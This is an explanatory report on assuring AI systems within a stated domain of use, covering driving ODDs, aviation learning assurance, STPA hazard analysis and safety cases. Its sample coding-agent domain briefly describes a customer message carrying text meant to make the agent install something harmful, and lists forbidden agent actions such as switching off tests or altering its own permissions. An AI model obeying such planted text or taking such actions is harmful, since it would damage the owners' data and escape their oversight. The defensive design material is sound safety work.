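# Assuring the safety of AI systems within a stated domain of use, and protecting the data and equipment they affect

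## Why safety depends on a stated domain of use

Safety assurance is the work that gives people good reason to believe a system will not do unacceptable harm. Engineers have practised it for decades on aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. They now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including self-driving cars, software that runs industrial machinery, and agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or calling online services. In each field, engineers conclude that a system is safe for certain tasks under certain conditions. Those tasks and conditions make up the system's domain of use, and the word "safe" has no definite meaning unless they are stated.

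A high accuracy score cannot replace a stated domain of use. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a detector that finds stop signs in images from a car's camera. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a detector finds 985 of the 1,000 signs in a test set, and that all 15 misses are among the only 20 images that show fog. The detector scores 98.5 per cent but misses three-quarters of the signs in fog. This weakness would not matter on a dry motorway, but in a foggy town it could cause the car to drive through junctions at speed.

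Even without fog, the same detector is more dangerous on roads with more signs. To set a safety requirement, Paterson and colleagues start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, and then need to know how many signs the car will meet over that distance. If the detector misses a share *p* of signs and the car meets *n* signs per 1,000 miles, the detector will miss an average of *p* × *n* signs over that distance. With *p* at one in a thousand, it will miss an average of one sign every 200,000 miles on a route with 5 signs per 1,000 miles, and one every 2,000 miles on a route with 500, which is a hundred times as often.

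The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is investigating how Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance system performs in reduced visibility. It opened the inquiry in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to cover about 3.2 million cars. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), the regulator found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system had failed to detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras and had not left drivers enough time to react. Tesla responded that it had updated the camera hardware and improved the software. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) lists nine crashes covered by the inquiry, one of them fatal, in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. These crashes show why a safety figure for all driving would not settle whether the system is safe in poor visibility, but because the regulator chose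 them for their poor visibility, they cannot show how much worse the system performs in glare than in clear light.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary is older than AI. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the probability depends on exposure to the hazard, how often a dangerous event follows, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Risk therefore depends on where and how a machine is used as well as on the machine itself, so a delivery robot in a fenced yard carries a different risk from the same robot on the pavement outside a school.

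ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. What is tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values. ISO/IEC discourages using "safe" as an adjective because readers take it to promise freedom from all risk, so it prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a state of the system itself that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. Designers cannot control the wind around a nuclear plant, but they can control the release of radioactive material. By the same reasoning, the hazard in the example is a car that approaches a stop sign without slowing down. The fog is part of the surroundings, although people new to the subject often call it the hazard. The domain also determines which "worst surroundings" the designers have to consider.

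Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, together with the work that produces that confidence. Its main product is often a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts the usual definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The safety claim therefore includes the domain of use.

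The evidence comes from verification, which checks that a system meets its requirements, and validation, which checks that the requirements are the right ones. Paterson and colleagues require their sign detector to reach at least 0.90 on a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many signs it finds, how many of its detections are real and how accurately it places them. Verification means running the detector on new images to see whether it reaches 0.90. Validation means checking whether a car whose detector scores 0.90 would stop in time, since a detector can meet the requirement and still be dangerous if the threshold is wrong. They suggest using expert review or simulation for validation.

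### The operational design domain

The best-known written form of a domain of use comes from driving. In January 2014, SAE International, an engineering body that publishes vehicle standards, issued J3016, its classification of driving automation. It used the term "driving modes" for situations such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. The September 2016 revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), introduced "operational design domain" (ODD) as the preferred term for many of these uses. SAE International later advised against using "driving mode" in this sense at all, because the term is imprecise and excludes many of the conditions that matter.

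SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions for which developers specifically designed an automated driving system or one of its features. An ODD can restrict weather, place and time of day, and can require certain road or traffic characteristics to be present or absent. One example is a lorry that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on prescribed roads. All the conditions must hold at once, so a feature designed for motorways in fair weather is outside its ODD on a motorway in bad weather.

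Automated airport shuttles show how much a narrow domain can achieve. SAE International places them at Level 4, the second-highest of its six levels, at which the system does all the driving within a limited domain and brings the vehicle to a stable stop when something goes wrong. These shuttles have run for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers, which keep out many of the hazards that cameras and software have to handle on an open road.

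An ODD is a statement of design intent, however, and is not evidence that the vehicle is safe. The manufacturer writes it, sometimes with revenue as well as engineering in mind, and J3016 imposes no requirements. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, the developer must still demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control to a human driver. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions, further restrictions may be necessary.

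A company could abuse a stated domain by shrinking it on paper until the safety claim was easy to defend, then blaming the user for every accident outside it. That is hard to justify under ISO/IEC's guide, which says designers should consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. If drivers will predictably switch on a motorway feature in town, the manufacturer has to deal with that risk too.

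*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes extending the ODD beyond driving to AI in general, with headings such as the field of application, the people involved and the assets at stake. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task, and that nobody should begin by trying. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. The argument seems sound, but this is a position paper, and it does not settle how to estimate the likelihood of a harm once the domain is known, which is perhaps the harder half of the problem for these models.

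### Safety and security

Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which keeps a system from harming its surroundings, from security, which keeps outsiders, who are often hostile, from harming the system. Security also protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so that secrets stay secret, data stay correct and the service keeps running. Success at one does not imply success at the other, since the sign detector will still miss signs in fog even if a team secures it against every intruder.

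Safety and security overlap when an attack on the system causes harm in the world. If an intruder alters the training images so that the model misses stop signs, the security breach creates a hazard on the road. Khlaaf therefore treats a threat as one possible kind of hazard and would make the analysis of attacks part of a wider safety assessment.

Protective devices can also cause harm. Leveson and Thomas describe a car-rental company in coastal Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on the local ferries move with their engines off, so the device disabled them on board, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. No component had failed. The device worked as its designers intended, but in a place they had apparently not considered. A written domain of use that mentioned ferries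 might have revealed the problem before the device was built.

### What the domain is used for at each stage

A system passes through eight stages, and the stated domain has a use in every one:

1. Concept: the developers choose the tasks and places, and the choice determines which hazards they have to look for.
2. Requirements: engineers turn the domain into ranges of conditions, such as four grades of rain and four of fog, over which the system has to reach its required score.
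3. Data and training: the team uses the domain to decide which examples to collect and which to throw out, such as German road signs in a data set for British roads.
4. Testing: testers use it to find the extremes and the awkward combinations, for instance a half-hidden sign in fog and low light.
5. Release: whoever approves the system limits the permission to the domain that the evidence covers.
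6. Operation: a runtime monitor, a component that checks conditions while the system runs, compares them with the domain and triggers a fallback, such as stopping, when they no longer match.
7. Change: when someone alters the model, the camera or the area served, engineers compare the new situation with the old domain to see which evidence still applies.
8. Retirement: the record of where the system ran and what it could reach tells the owner which equipment, stored data and access rights to remove.

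Published methods do not cover these stages equally. Hawkins and colleagues limit their guidance to work before deployment, although they expect developers to think ahead to operation and maintenance. ISO/IEC's guide also covers later stages, through disposal, but in much more general terms.

### Why learned components strain older methods

Ordinary safety-critical software starts from a written specification. Engineers divide it into smaller requirements and write code to satisfy each one, so that a reviewer can trace a line of code back to its requirement and forward to the test that checks it. As Khlaaf points out, faults in such software are systematic. They have a definite cause and persist until somebody changes the design. The established approach is therefore to design and check the software rigorously, and standards require more rigour for more dangerous functions.

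Machine learning developers have no complete specification to start from. In supervised learning, the kind that Paterson and colleagues treat, developers supply *n* examples, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where each *x* is an image and each *y* is its correct label. They assume that some unknown function *f* gives the correct label for every possible image, and training adjusts a second function, *h*, to approximate *f*. The complete specification would be *f*, but nobody can write it down, which is why developers train a model instead. The examples cover only a tiny fraction of possible images, since a single frame of high-definition video consists of more than six million numbers. For any other image, the behaviour of *h* is whatever training happened to produce. As Khlaaf puts it, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Reading all the training code therefore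 does not tell a reviewer what the detector does in fog.

The data take the place of the specification, and nobody can judge them without a stated domain. Paterson and colleagues ask whether a data set is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A relevant data set represents the place where the system will work, and a complete one covers the conditions found there, so neither quality can be assessed until somebody has described that place. Even their coarse description, which divides rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage into three or four grades each, yields 1,728 combinations, and they ask for samples of every viable one.

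Mathematical proof can provide some of the missing assurance. They describe a method that can guarantee their detector classifies images correctly up to a certain density of fog, but the guarantee covers only the images in the verification set, and such techniques do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry. They also exclude generative models, including the large language models on which many agents run. For those models, the gap between the examples and the eventual job is, if anything, wider.

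The safety of conventional software also depends on its surroundings. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, and they gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. As Leveson and Thomas recount, the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A careful reader of the lander's requirements could have noticed the omission. A trained detector has no such list of its behaviour, so its developers depend far more on the description of the domain and on tests that cover it.

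### Data, software and equipment as things to protect

The lander's destruction was a loss that safety engineering exists to prevent, even though nobody was aboard. ISO/IEC count damage to property as harm. Leveson and Thomas go further and define a loss as losing anything stakeholders value, such as the vehicle, objects outside it or sensitive information. Khlaaf includes data, computing power and software tools among the assets an organisation must account for. By these definitions, a hazard is any condition that can lead to harm to people, property, data or the environment, so an agent that deletes a company's database has caused harm.

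The important entries in a car's domain are roads, weather and traffic, whereas an agent's domain has to list the files it may read, the records it may change and the machines it may control, because those are what it can damage. Leveson and Thomas derive safety constraints by inverting hazards. If the hazard is that an agent can overwrite the only copy of the customer records, one constraint is that it must never be able to do so. They also write constraints for when the hazard occurs anyway, which in this example would require somebody to detect the overwriting and restore the records.

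ISO/IEC rank the ways to meet such constraints. Design changes that remove the hazard come first, guards and protective devices second, and information for the user last, since guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Withholding the agent's permission to overwrite is a design change. A confirmation prompt before each change is a guard, and a tired employee will eventually approve a change that should have been rejected.

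## Writing down the domain of use

A written domain of use should let an engineer decide, for any situation, whether the system may operate in it. "Main roads in good weather" is too vague, because two engineers can disagree about whether drizzle counts as good weather. To write something more exact, engineers choose the attributes that matter, give each one a range, forbid certain combinations, and compare the result with the conditions the system will meet. The vocabulary for this is most developed for road vehicles, so they are the easiest first example.

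### A domain for a road vehicle

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) sorts the attributes of a road ODD into three groups. Scenery is whatever does not move, such as road types, junctions, tunnels and kerbs. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity (the positioning signals and data links the vehicle depends on). Dynamic elements are the traffic, including pedestrians and animals, and the vehicle's own speed. The driver or remote dispatcher is not part of the ODD but has to know its limits.

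BSI, the British standards body, published this specification as PAS 1883. ISO drew on it for an international standard, *Road Vehicles* (2023), known as ISO 34503, which also sets requirements for the format of an ODD. The standard applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4, because a Level 5 vehicle can by definition drive everywhere and has no limits to write down. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) turned PAS 1883 into a guide to using ISO 34503.

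A short ODD can cover more conditions than a long one, because leaving out a detail does not exclude it. In the ISO format, developers who leave out an attribute are assuming that it has no effect on the system, and they have to check that assumption later. Khastgir's specification treats broad terms similarly. A developer who lists "roundabouts" without further detail commits to handling every kind, including double and mini roundabouts.

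Ranges need units and a method of measurement. Khastgir's suggested bands define heavy rain as 7.6 to 50 mm an hour, but rainfall can vary over seconds and tens of metres, so the developer also has to state the period and area over which the figure is averaged. If a vehicle's limit is 10 mm an hour and the rainfall is measured at a weather station across town, the vehicle may still drive through a burst of 30 mm an hour. Snowfall is harder to measure directly, and its bands are based on visibility, with snow classed as heavy when a person can see less than half a kilometre.

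Some conditions are acceptable separately but not together. Khastgir gives the example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 mph in the dry but only 40 mph in rain. A written rule can express this more easily than a checklist with one row per attribute. Limits stated in one format can also be missing from the other, as in the published ODD for a trial at London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The checklist allows snow and standing water on the ground only in small depths, while the text version allows both and mentions no depth. The text version limits wind to 15 metres per second and rain to 10 mm an hour, but the checklist has no rows for weather.

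The following sample, with invented values, describes a driverless shuttle that runs between a railway station and a hospital.

| Group | Attribute | Allowed | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Place | One mapped route of 4 km | Everywhere else |
| Scenery | Road type | Distributor and minor roads with limits up to 30 mph | Motorways, A-roads |
| Scenery | Junctions | T-junctions, crossroads with signals | Roundabouts, rail crossings |
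| Scenery | Surface | Dry or wet asphalt | Ice, snow, flooding |
| Environment | Rain | Up to 7.6 mm an hour, averaged over one minute at a gauge on the route | Heavier rain |
| Environment | Visibility in fog | 200 m or more | Less than 200 m |
| Environment | Light | Daylight above 2,000 lux; dimmer light where street lamps work | Unlit sections after dark |
| Environment | Connectivity | GPS position and a 4G link to the dispatcher | Loss of either |
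| Dynamic | Other road users | Cars, buses, cyclists, pedestrians, animals | Police officers directing traffic |
| Dynamic | Own speed | Up to 25 mph | Higher speeds |

Three further rules cover combinations:

- In rain above 2.5 mm an hour, the maximum speed is 15 mph.
- In any rain, the shuttle does not run when the light is below 2,000 lux.
- On school days, it does not use the stretch beside the school between 8.15 and 9.00.

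Validation starts with records from the actual route. A year of rain gauge readings would show how many hours of service the rules would cancel, and a few weeks of video would show what is missing from the table. For instance, the table does not mention refuse lorries, which block narrow streets every week. Under the ISO convention, leaving them out means assuming that they make no difference to the shuttle. The developers would have to test that assumption or add a row.

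### Aviation's two levels

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, asks for an operational domain (OD), which covers the whole system, and an ODD, which covers only the learned component. Car makers use "ODD" for the conditions in which the whole driving system works, so engineers from the two industries can easily misunderstand each other. The guidance is not yet binding, and EASA proposed a new issue in June 2026.

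EASA wants the second level because a description of the whole system is too coarse for choosing training data. An airline may need to know that a system works between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the team training a neural network needs to know which numbers the network will receive, over what ranges and how often.

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) wrote both levels for pyCASX, a program that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. It is modelled on ACAS X, a family of systems that look up their advice in precalculated tables. These tables are too large to store easily on certified aircraft computers, so pyCASX compresses them into neural networks. One part of the program gives vertical advice and another gives horizontal advice.

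They began with a concept of operations, a plain description of who uses the system, for what, and in which scenarios. From this they derived an OD that allows aeroplanes flying at up to 600 knots in one class of airspace, with GPS and a radio broadcast of each aircraft's position. The OD excludes all adverse weather and limits traffic to 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile. It also requires that the aeroplane can climb or descend at no less than 2,000 feet a minute, because advice to climb is useless to an aeroplane that cannot climb fast enough to follow it.

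For each network's ODD, they selected the attributes from the OD that affected that network's task. They dropped latitude and longitude but kept flight rules, which influence how aircraft move and therefore the data. They replaced altitude with the difference in height between two aircraft, because a network giving vertical advice depends on that difference and not on how high they both are. They set the range at 10,000 feet because each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute and the network looks 60 seconds ahead.

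Werner and colleagues also added columns for the sensor that supplies each value and for the distribution of the values. The distribution matters because statistical claims about a model's performance on new data hold only if those data come from the same distribution as the training data. A model trained mostly on aircraft in level flight could do badly in steep climbs even if both lie within the stated range.

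Werner and colleagues' ODD for horizontal advice is much more detailed than an earlier one from MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning. MLEAP's has six attributes. Werner and colleagues count 16 in theirs, although their table has 18 rows. The additions include how fast the pilot's own aircraft can turn and the type of aircraft, without which helicopters could enter the training data.

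The finer ODD still has serious gaps. Like earlier research, it sets the pilot's reaction time to zero seconds, which, taken literally, excludes every human pilot. It also assumes that GPS has no error. The distribution column is empty except for attributes with a single fixed value, because the other distributions depend on data that the team had not yet collected. The table format also cannot express conditions that involve several attributes, or changes over time. For example, some flight rules may narrow the safe range of another attribute, but the table can show only the widest range that any rule permits.

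### Conditions missing from the list

A longer list of attributes is not necessarily complete. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues started from the data and asked what kinds a learned component could receive in service, and how each kind relates to the written domain.

The example is a model used during take-off. Its ODD has two parameters: altitude, from sea level to 15,000 feet, and Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound, from 0 to 0.4. The surrounding component also has to handle airports as low as 1,300 feet below sea level, but there are too few recorded take-offs from such places to train a model. The same point can therefore belong to different categories for the model and the component. Mach 0.1 at sea level, for example, is on the boundary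 of the model's domain but well inside the component's. The categories for the model are as follows.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level; Mach 0 at 15,000 ft is infeasible, as no runway is that high |
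| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Wrong data that an error has placed inside the domain | The same outlier, scaled by mistake to 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Data inside the stated ranges that a missing parameter would have excluded | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in warmer air than in the training data |

An incomplete ODD can exclude conditions it should include. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so a model for all aircraft needs a limit nearer Mach 0.5. If the limit is too low, a monitor can flag these flights as outliers, and engineers can then extend the domain.

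Novelty is more dangerous because the ODD includes conditions that it should exclude. In the example, the ODD omits air temperature. Warmer air changes the relation between the aircraft's speed and its Mach number, so the model gives a response that suits Mach 0.225 when the right point is Mach 0.3. Both values are within range, so a monitor that checks only altitude and Mach number cannot detect the error. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a monitor could detect the difference only if the relevant feature were already among the parameters. A check on outputs will catch the bad response if it is out of range. Otherwise, engineers have to find the missing parameter through testing, expert review or experience in service.

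This is the completeness problem, and none of these methods solves it. Standards, experts and systematic lists all reduce the chance of an omission, but they cannot show that nothing is missing, because the evidence would have to cover attributes that nobody has thought of.

### Inferring the domain from recorded data

If experts cannot list every limit and combination, a computer might derive them from records of where a system has operated. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) do this in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* with kernels, which are functions that measure how close a new situation is to a recorded one.

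The input is a set of recorded situations that people have labelled as inside the domain, each a list of numbers such as speed and relative altitude. There may also be examples labelled as outside. The program first merges records that are identical to within the sensors' resolution, so that a situation does not gain weight merely because the recorder logged it a thousand times. Each remaining record *i* becomes an anchor with its own kernel:

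αᵢ(*x*) = exp(−½ × the sum over *k* of (*x*ₖ − *x*ᵢₖ)² / *v*ᵢₖ)

Here *x* is the new situation, *k* runs over the parameters, and *v*ᵢₖ sets how far the anchor's influence extends along parameter *k*. The value is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The program then combines all *N* anchors into one affinity score:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

A situation that scores 0.6 against each of two anchors and 0 against the rest has an affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, so several nearby anchors give a higher affinity than one alone.

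The width of each kernel depends on the gap to the nearest other anchor. Anchors that are close together have kernels wide enough to bridge the gaps between them. An isolated anchor gets a much narrower kernel, so that one odd record does not bring a large unexplored region into the domain. If an anchor's gap along one parameter is three times the typical gap, *v* falls to about 5 per cent of its maximum.

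If there are examples from outside the domain, the program scores them first. When one scores too high, the program shrinks the kernel that contributes most to that score and repeats the check until every outside example scores below a fixed limit. It then sets the threshold for counting a situation as inside the domain. It scores some inside records that were set aside and picks a threshold that wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of them, such as 10 per cent. For any new situation, the program outputs a score and a yes or no on whether the situation belongs to the domain.

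Christensen and colleagues tested the method on vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance networks of the kind used in pyCASX, for which they already knew the true domain. They used 622,110 anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, then scored a million test situations for each. More than 99 per cent of the situations the method accepted were inside the true domain. With the threshold set for 10 per cent false exclusions, however, it accepted only 59 per cent of the vertical situations inside the true domain and 46 per cent of the horizontal ones. The 10 per cent rate applies to future situations that resemble the records, which did not cover large parts of the true domain.

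The method did much better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the records. In one test, with a region removed from the vertical domain, the hull wrongly accepted 55 per cent of the test points in the gap, compared with 4.2 per cent for the kernels. After the program received examples from the gap labelled as outside, the error fell to 0.55 per cent.

These results support using kernels to find combinations that a table of separate ranges would miss, but not to decide what is safe. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the score reflects where data are dense, so a dangerous condition that appears often in the records ends up inside the domain unless someone labels it. They did not test the effect of wrong labels or of conditions changing after development. They present the result as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case and as a supplement to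 expert judgment. The method also does not solve the completeness problem, because no calculation on the records can reveal that air temperature mattered if nobody recorded it.

### Human descriptions and model behaviour

*Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) raises a more basic objection. Engineers describe a domain in terms of roads, signs and weather, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers, so the conditions in which it works may be quite different from the ones engineers describe. Fog and rain are difficult for people, but not necessarily for a given network. The paper includes a photograph of street art on a building, which a widely used object detector labelled as a bus. The shuttle could pass a mural like that and still meet every condition in its ODD.

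One proposal responds to the fear that a detailed operational design domain (ODD) will give engineers false confidence. Engineers would keep the human description for designing the system, then probe the trained network to find where it actually works and use the gaps between the two in the safety analysis. They would retrain the network only when a gap is serious and no other part of the system can compensate for it better, because each retraining may move the gaps. The proposal's proponents say they do not know how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the network's internal representation into terms that a safety engineer can use.

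One reply is that aviation's second level already takes some account of the model, since Werner and colleagues convert attributes into the form the component receives and record the characteristics of its sensors. This works fairly well for pyCASX, whose inputs are a few physical quantities, but less well for cameras. Werner and colleagues concede that developers of deep networks often cannot tell which patterns in the data most influence the model. Kernels do not resolve the objection either, since they describe the recorded situations without using the network.

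A better reply is that people need the human description for decisions that no map of the network could support. A dispatcher deciding whether to send out the shuttle this morning and a regulator deciding where it may run both need terms such as rain and roundabouts. Ryan and McDermid are right that such a description cannot show where the network will fail. Their argument is a good reason to test the network for failures inside its stated domain, but not to stop writing the domain down.

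### Domains for general-purpose models

Unlike a shuttle, which has one job, a large language model can draft a contract, suggest a diagnosis or write software. Khlaaf considers risk assessment intractable without a stated domain and asks for a separate assessment of each intended use, even when several uses share the same hazard, because its causes and consequences may differ.

Her proposed ODD has five categories:

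- Application: the field of use, such as health, law or finance.
- Users: everyone involved, including the people whose data trained the model, those who labelled the data, and any human who is supposed to supervise it.
- Vector: the route by which a hazard arises or spreads, such as a sensor, the training data, the model or an interface.
- Protected characteristics: age, disability, race, sex and other grounds on which a system might treat people unfairly.
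- Assets: what could be lost or damaged, including data, computing power, money and physical property.

Assessors choose an application, work through the other categories, and record the hazards that arise from each combination. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represent some groups. The application is health, the user is the end user, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the asset is data. The classifier could miss cancers in people who are not white. She rates the severity as critical and the frequency as probable, each the second-highest grade on its scale.

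The categories are useful for finding hazards but less useful for marking the boundary of the domain. A dispatcher can check the rain gauge against the shuttle's ODD, but "race" is a prompt to look for unfair treatment, not a condition that changes from day to day. The main headings alone in Khlaaf's sample lists give more than 6,000 combinations for a single application, and assessors must use their judgment to decide which of them deserve attention.

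Khlaaf published the paper in March 2023 and posted it to a preprint server in June 2026. The models she discusses, including GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, mainly produced text or images for a person to use. Her lists include tools and interfaces but not the actions a system may take, which are the most important part of the domain for an agent.

### A sample domain for a coding agent

The next sample, also invented, is for an agent that maintains a company's invoicing software.

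| Part of the domain | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Fixing bugs and adding tests, from tickets that an engineer has assigned | New features; any change to login or payment code |
| Tools | Text editor, test runner, version control, installer for approved packages | Email, general web access, the cloud provider's control panel |
| Data | The invoicing source code and made-up customer records | Real customer records, passwords, other teams' code |
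| Environments | A temporary machine and a test database that a script can rebuild | The live service and its backups |
| People | Instructions from the invoicing team | Instructions found in files, web pages or customers' messages |
| Actions | Proposing a change for an engineer to review | Merging its own changes, deleting history, switching off tests or logs, altering its own permissions |

As on the road, some combinations need their own rules. The agent may install an approved package or work on a ticket that quotes a customer's message, but not both in the same session, because the message could contain text written to make the agent install something harmful.

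Anything left out of an agent's written domain of use should be forbidden. This is practical for tools because a company can list every tool that it gives an agent. Road engineers cannot list everything that might appear beside a road, so in a road ODD they list what matters and assume that the rest does not. How to enforce a list of permitted tools is a separate problem.

The description of the agent's surroundings can still be incomplete. Suppose an engineer once copied real customer records into the test database to track down a fault. The agent can then expose or destroy real data even when it works on the right ticket, with the right tools, in the right environment. Kaakai and colleagues would call this novelty, because every listed condition holds but the list omits the one that matters. To validate the domain, the company could compare it with the past year's tickets and inspect the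 contents of the test database.

An obvious objection to a stated domain is that people buy general-purpose models for their generality. A company that has to define every task in advance can't use the model for unexpected tasks, and it has to pay for a new assessment each time it adds a task. If the domain is too narrow, employees may also paste their work into another tool that has no stated domain.

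This complaint seems fairly weak for the invoicing agent. The domain restricts one deployment and leaves the model's knowledge intact, so the agent can still use what it has learned about databases or tax rules to fix a bug. Another team can deploy the same model with a different domain. The company can also define the tasks broadly while strictly limiting what the agent can access, for example by allowing any programming work on a temporary machine that holds nothing of value. It can then widen the domain as evidence accumulates, much as Khastgir expects developers of automated vehicles to add conditions in stages.

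The complaint is much stronger for a public chatbot. Its harms come largely from what people do with its answers, and limiting its access to files and tools does not prevent bad medical advice. The provider could confine it to a few assessed subjects, but that would make it a different product. A provider that keeps the chatbot general can still make safety claims, but only about particular uses it has assessed, such as summarising a document for an adult reader.

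## From hazards to a safety argument

Once engineers have written down the system's domain of use, they have to find out how the system could cause harm within it, set requirements that prevent the harm, and gather evidence that the system meets them. A safety case combines the hazards, requirements and evidence into one argument that other people can check.

### One hazard, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats an accident as a loss of control over the whole system, which can happen even when every part works. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, by Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, gives the example of an automated vehicle that drives over a snow-covered kerb at a bus stop and injures someone waiting there. The driverless shuttle from the previous section could do the same, and its developers might analyse the danger as follows.

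The analysts begin with the loss, an injured person, and the hazard, a shuttle that comes too close to people. "Camera failure" would be a poor choice of hazard because it is only one possible cause, and analysts who start from it tend to overlook the others. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the shuttle must keep a minimum distance from people.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. A dispatcher sends the shuttle out, the driving software commands the steering and brakes, and cameras return images. The software also keeps a process model, a stored picture of the shuttle's surroundings that includes the position of the kerb. The diagram alone can expose a flaw, such as a dispatcher who can stop the shuttle but cannot see that it has mounted the pavement.

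The developers then ask how each command could cause a hazard. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists six ways, applied here to the command to steer in towards the stop.

| Fault in the command | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Absent | The shuttle stops in the traffic lane |
| Incorrect | It turns too sharply and mounts the kerb |
| Mistimed | It turns too soon and crosses the pavement before the stop |
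| Out of sequence | It turns before slowing down and runs wide onto the pavement |
| Prolonged | It keeps turning when already parallel with the kerb |
| Stopped early | Its rear end stays in the traffic lane |

Four of these could injure someone on the pavement. The other two create a different hazard, a collision with traffic.

Last, the developers look for reasons the software might issue the bad command. For example, snow might hide the kerb, causing the process model to put the edge of the road in the wrong place. Ahlbrecht and colleagues separate the triggering condition (the snow) from the functional insufficiency (software not designed to handle covered kerbs). The terms come from ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a road vehicle has no fault but its intended function is inadequate.

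The shuttle's ODD does not rule this out, because it excludes snow only on the road surface. After a plough has passed, the asphalt is wet and the snow lies on the kerb, which satisfies every row of the table. The developers could exclude snow-covered kerbs or write a requirement: "When the shuttle cannot locate the kerb, it shall stop at least one metre short of the kerb's mapped position." They would then have to repeat the analysis, because a shuttle that stops further from the kerb may block traffic.

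STPA takes a lot of expert labour and depends heavily on the description of the domain. Ahlbrecht and colleagues point out that it can use information about operating conditions but offers no systematic way to list them. STPA is also harder to apply to learned components. According to *UniSTPA* (2025), a conventional analysis treats an end-to-end driving network, which turns sensor data directly into driving commands, as a single black box. Analysts can still identify the dangerous command, but they have little to examine when looking for its cause. *UniSTPA* adds layers to the control structure and looks for hazards at each stage of development, while *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets STPA's steps for systems that learn by trial and error.

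Hawkins and colleagues identify hazards by examining each decision the system makes. For each one, analysts tabulate the true state of the world, the state the software has registered, and the available options. If a box is in a robot's path and the software has not registered it, continuing causes a collision. The table also reveals hazards that a search for missed objects alone would overlook. For example, a car that registers a non-existent cyclist at a roundabout may stop unnecessarily, and the driver behind may hit it.

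### The top of the argument

Hawkins and colleagues call their whole method SACE, for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments. They draw its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols. A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim to prove. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the way of dividing a goal into smaller ones. A circle holds a solution, meaning a piece of evidence, and other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. For the shuttle, the top of the argument in version 1.1 (July 2026) would read:

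- Goal G0: The shuttle is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life.
  - Context: A description of the shuttle and a definition of "sufficiently safe".
  - Strategy S1: Argue separately about operation inside and outside the operating context.
    - Goal G1: The shuttle is sufficiently safe inside its operating context.
    - Goal G7: The shuttle remains sufficiently safe outside it.

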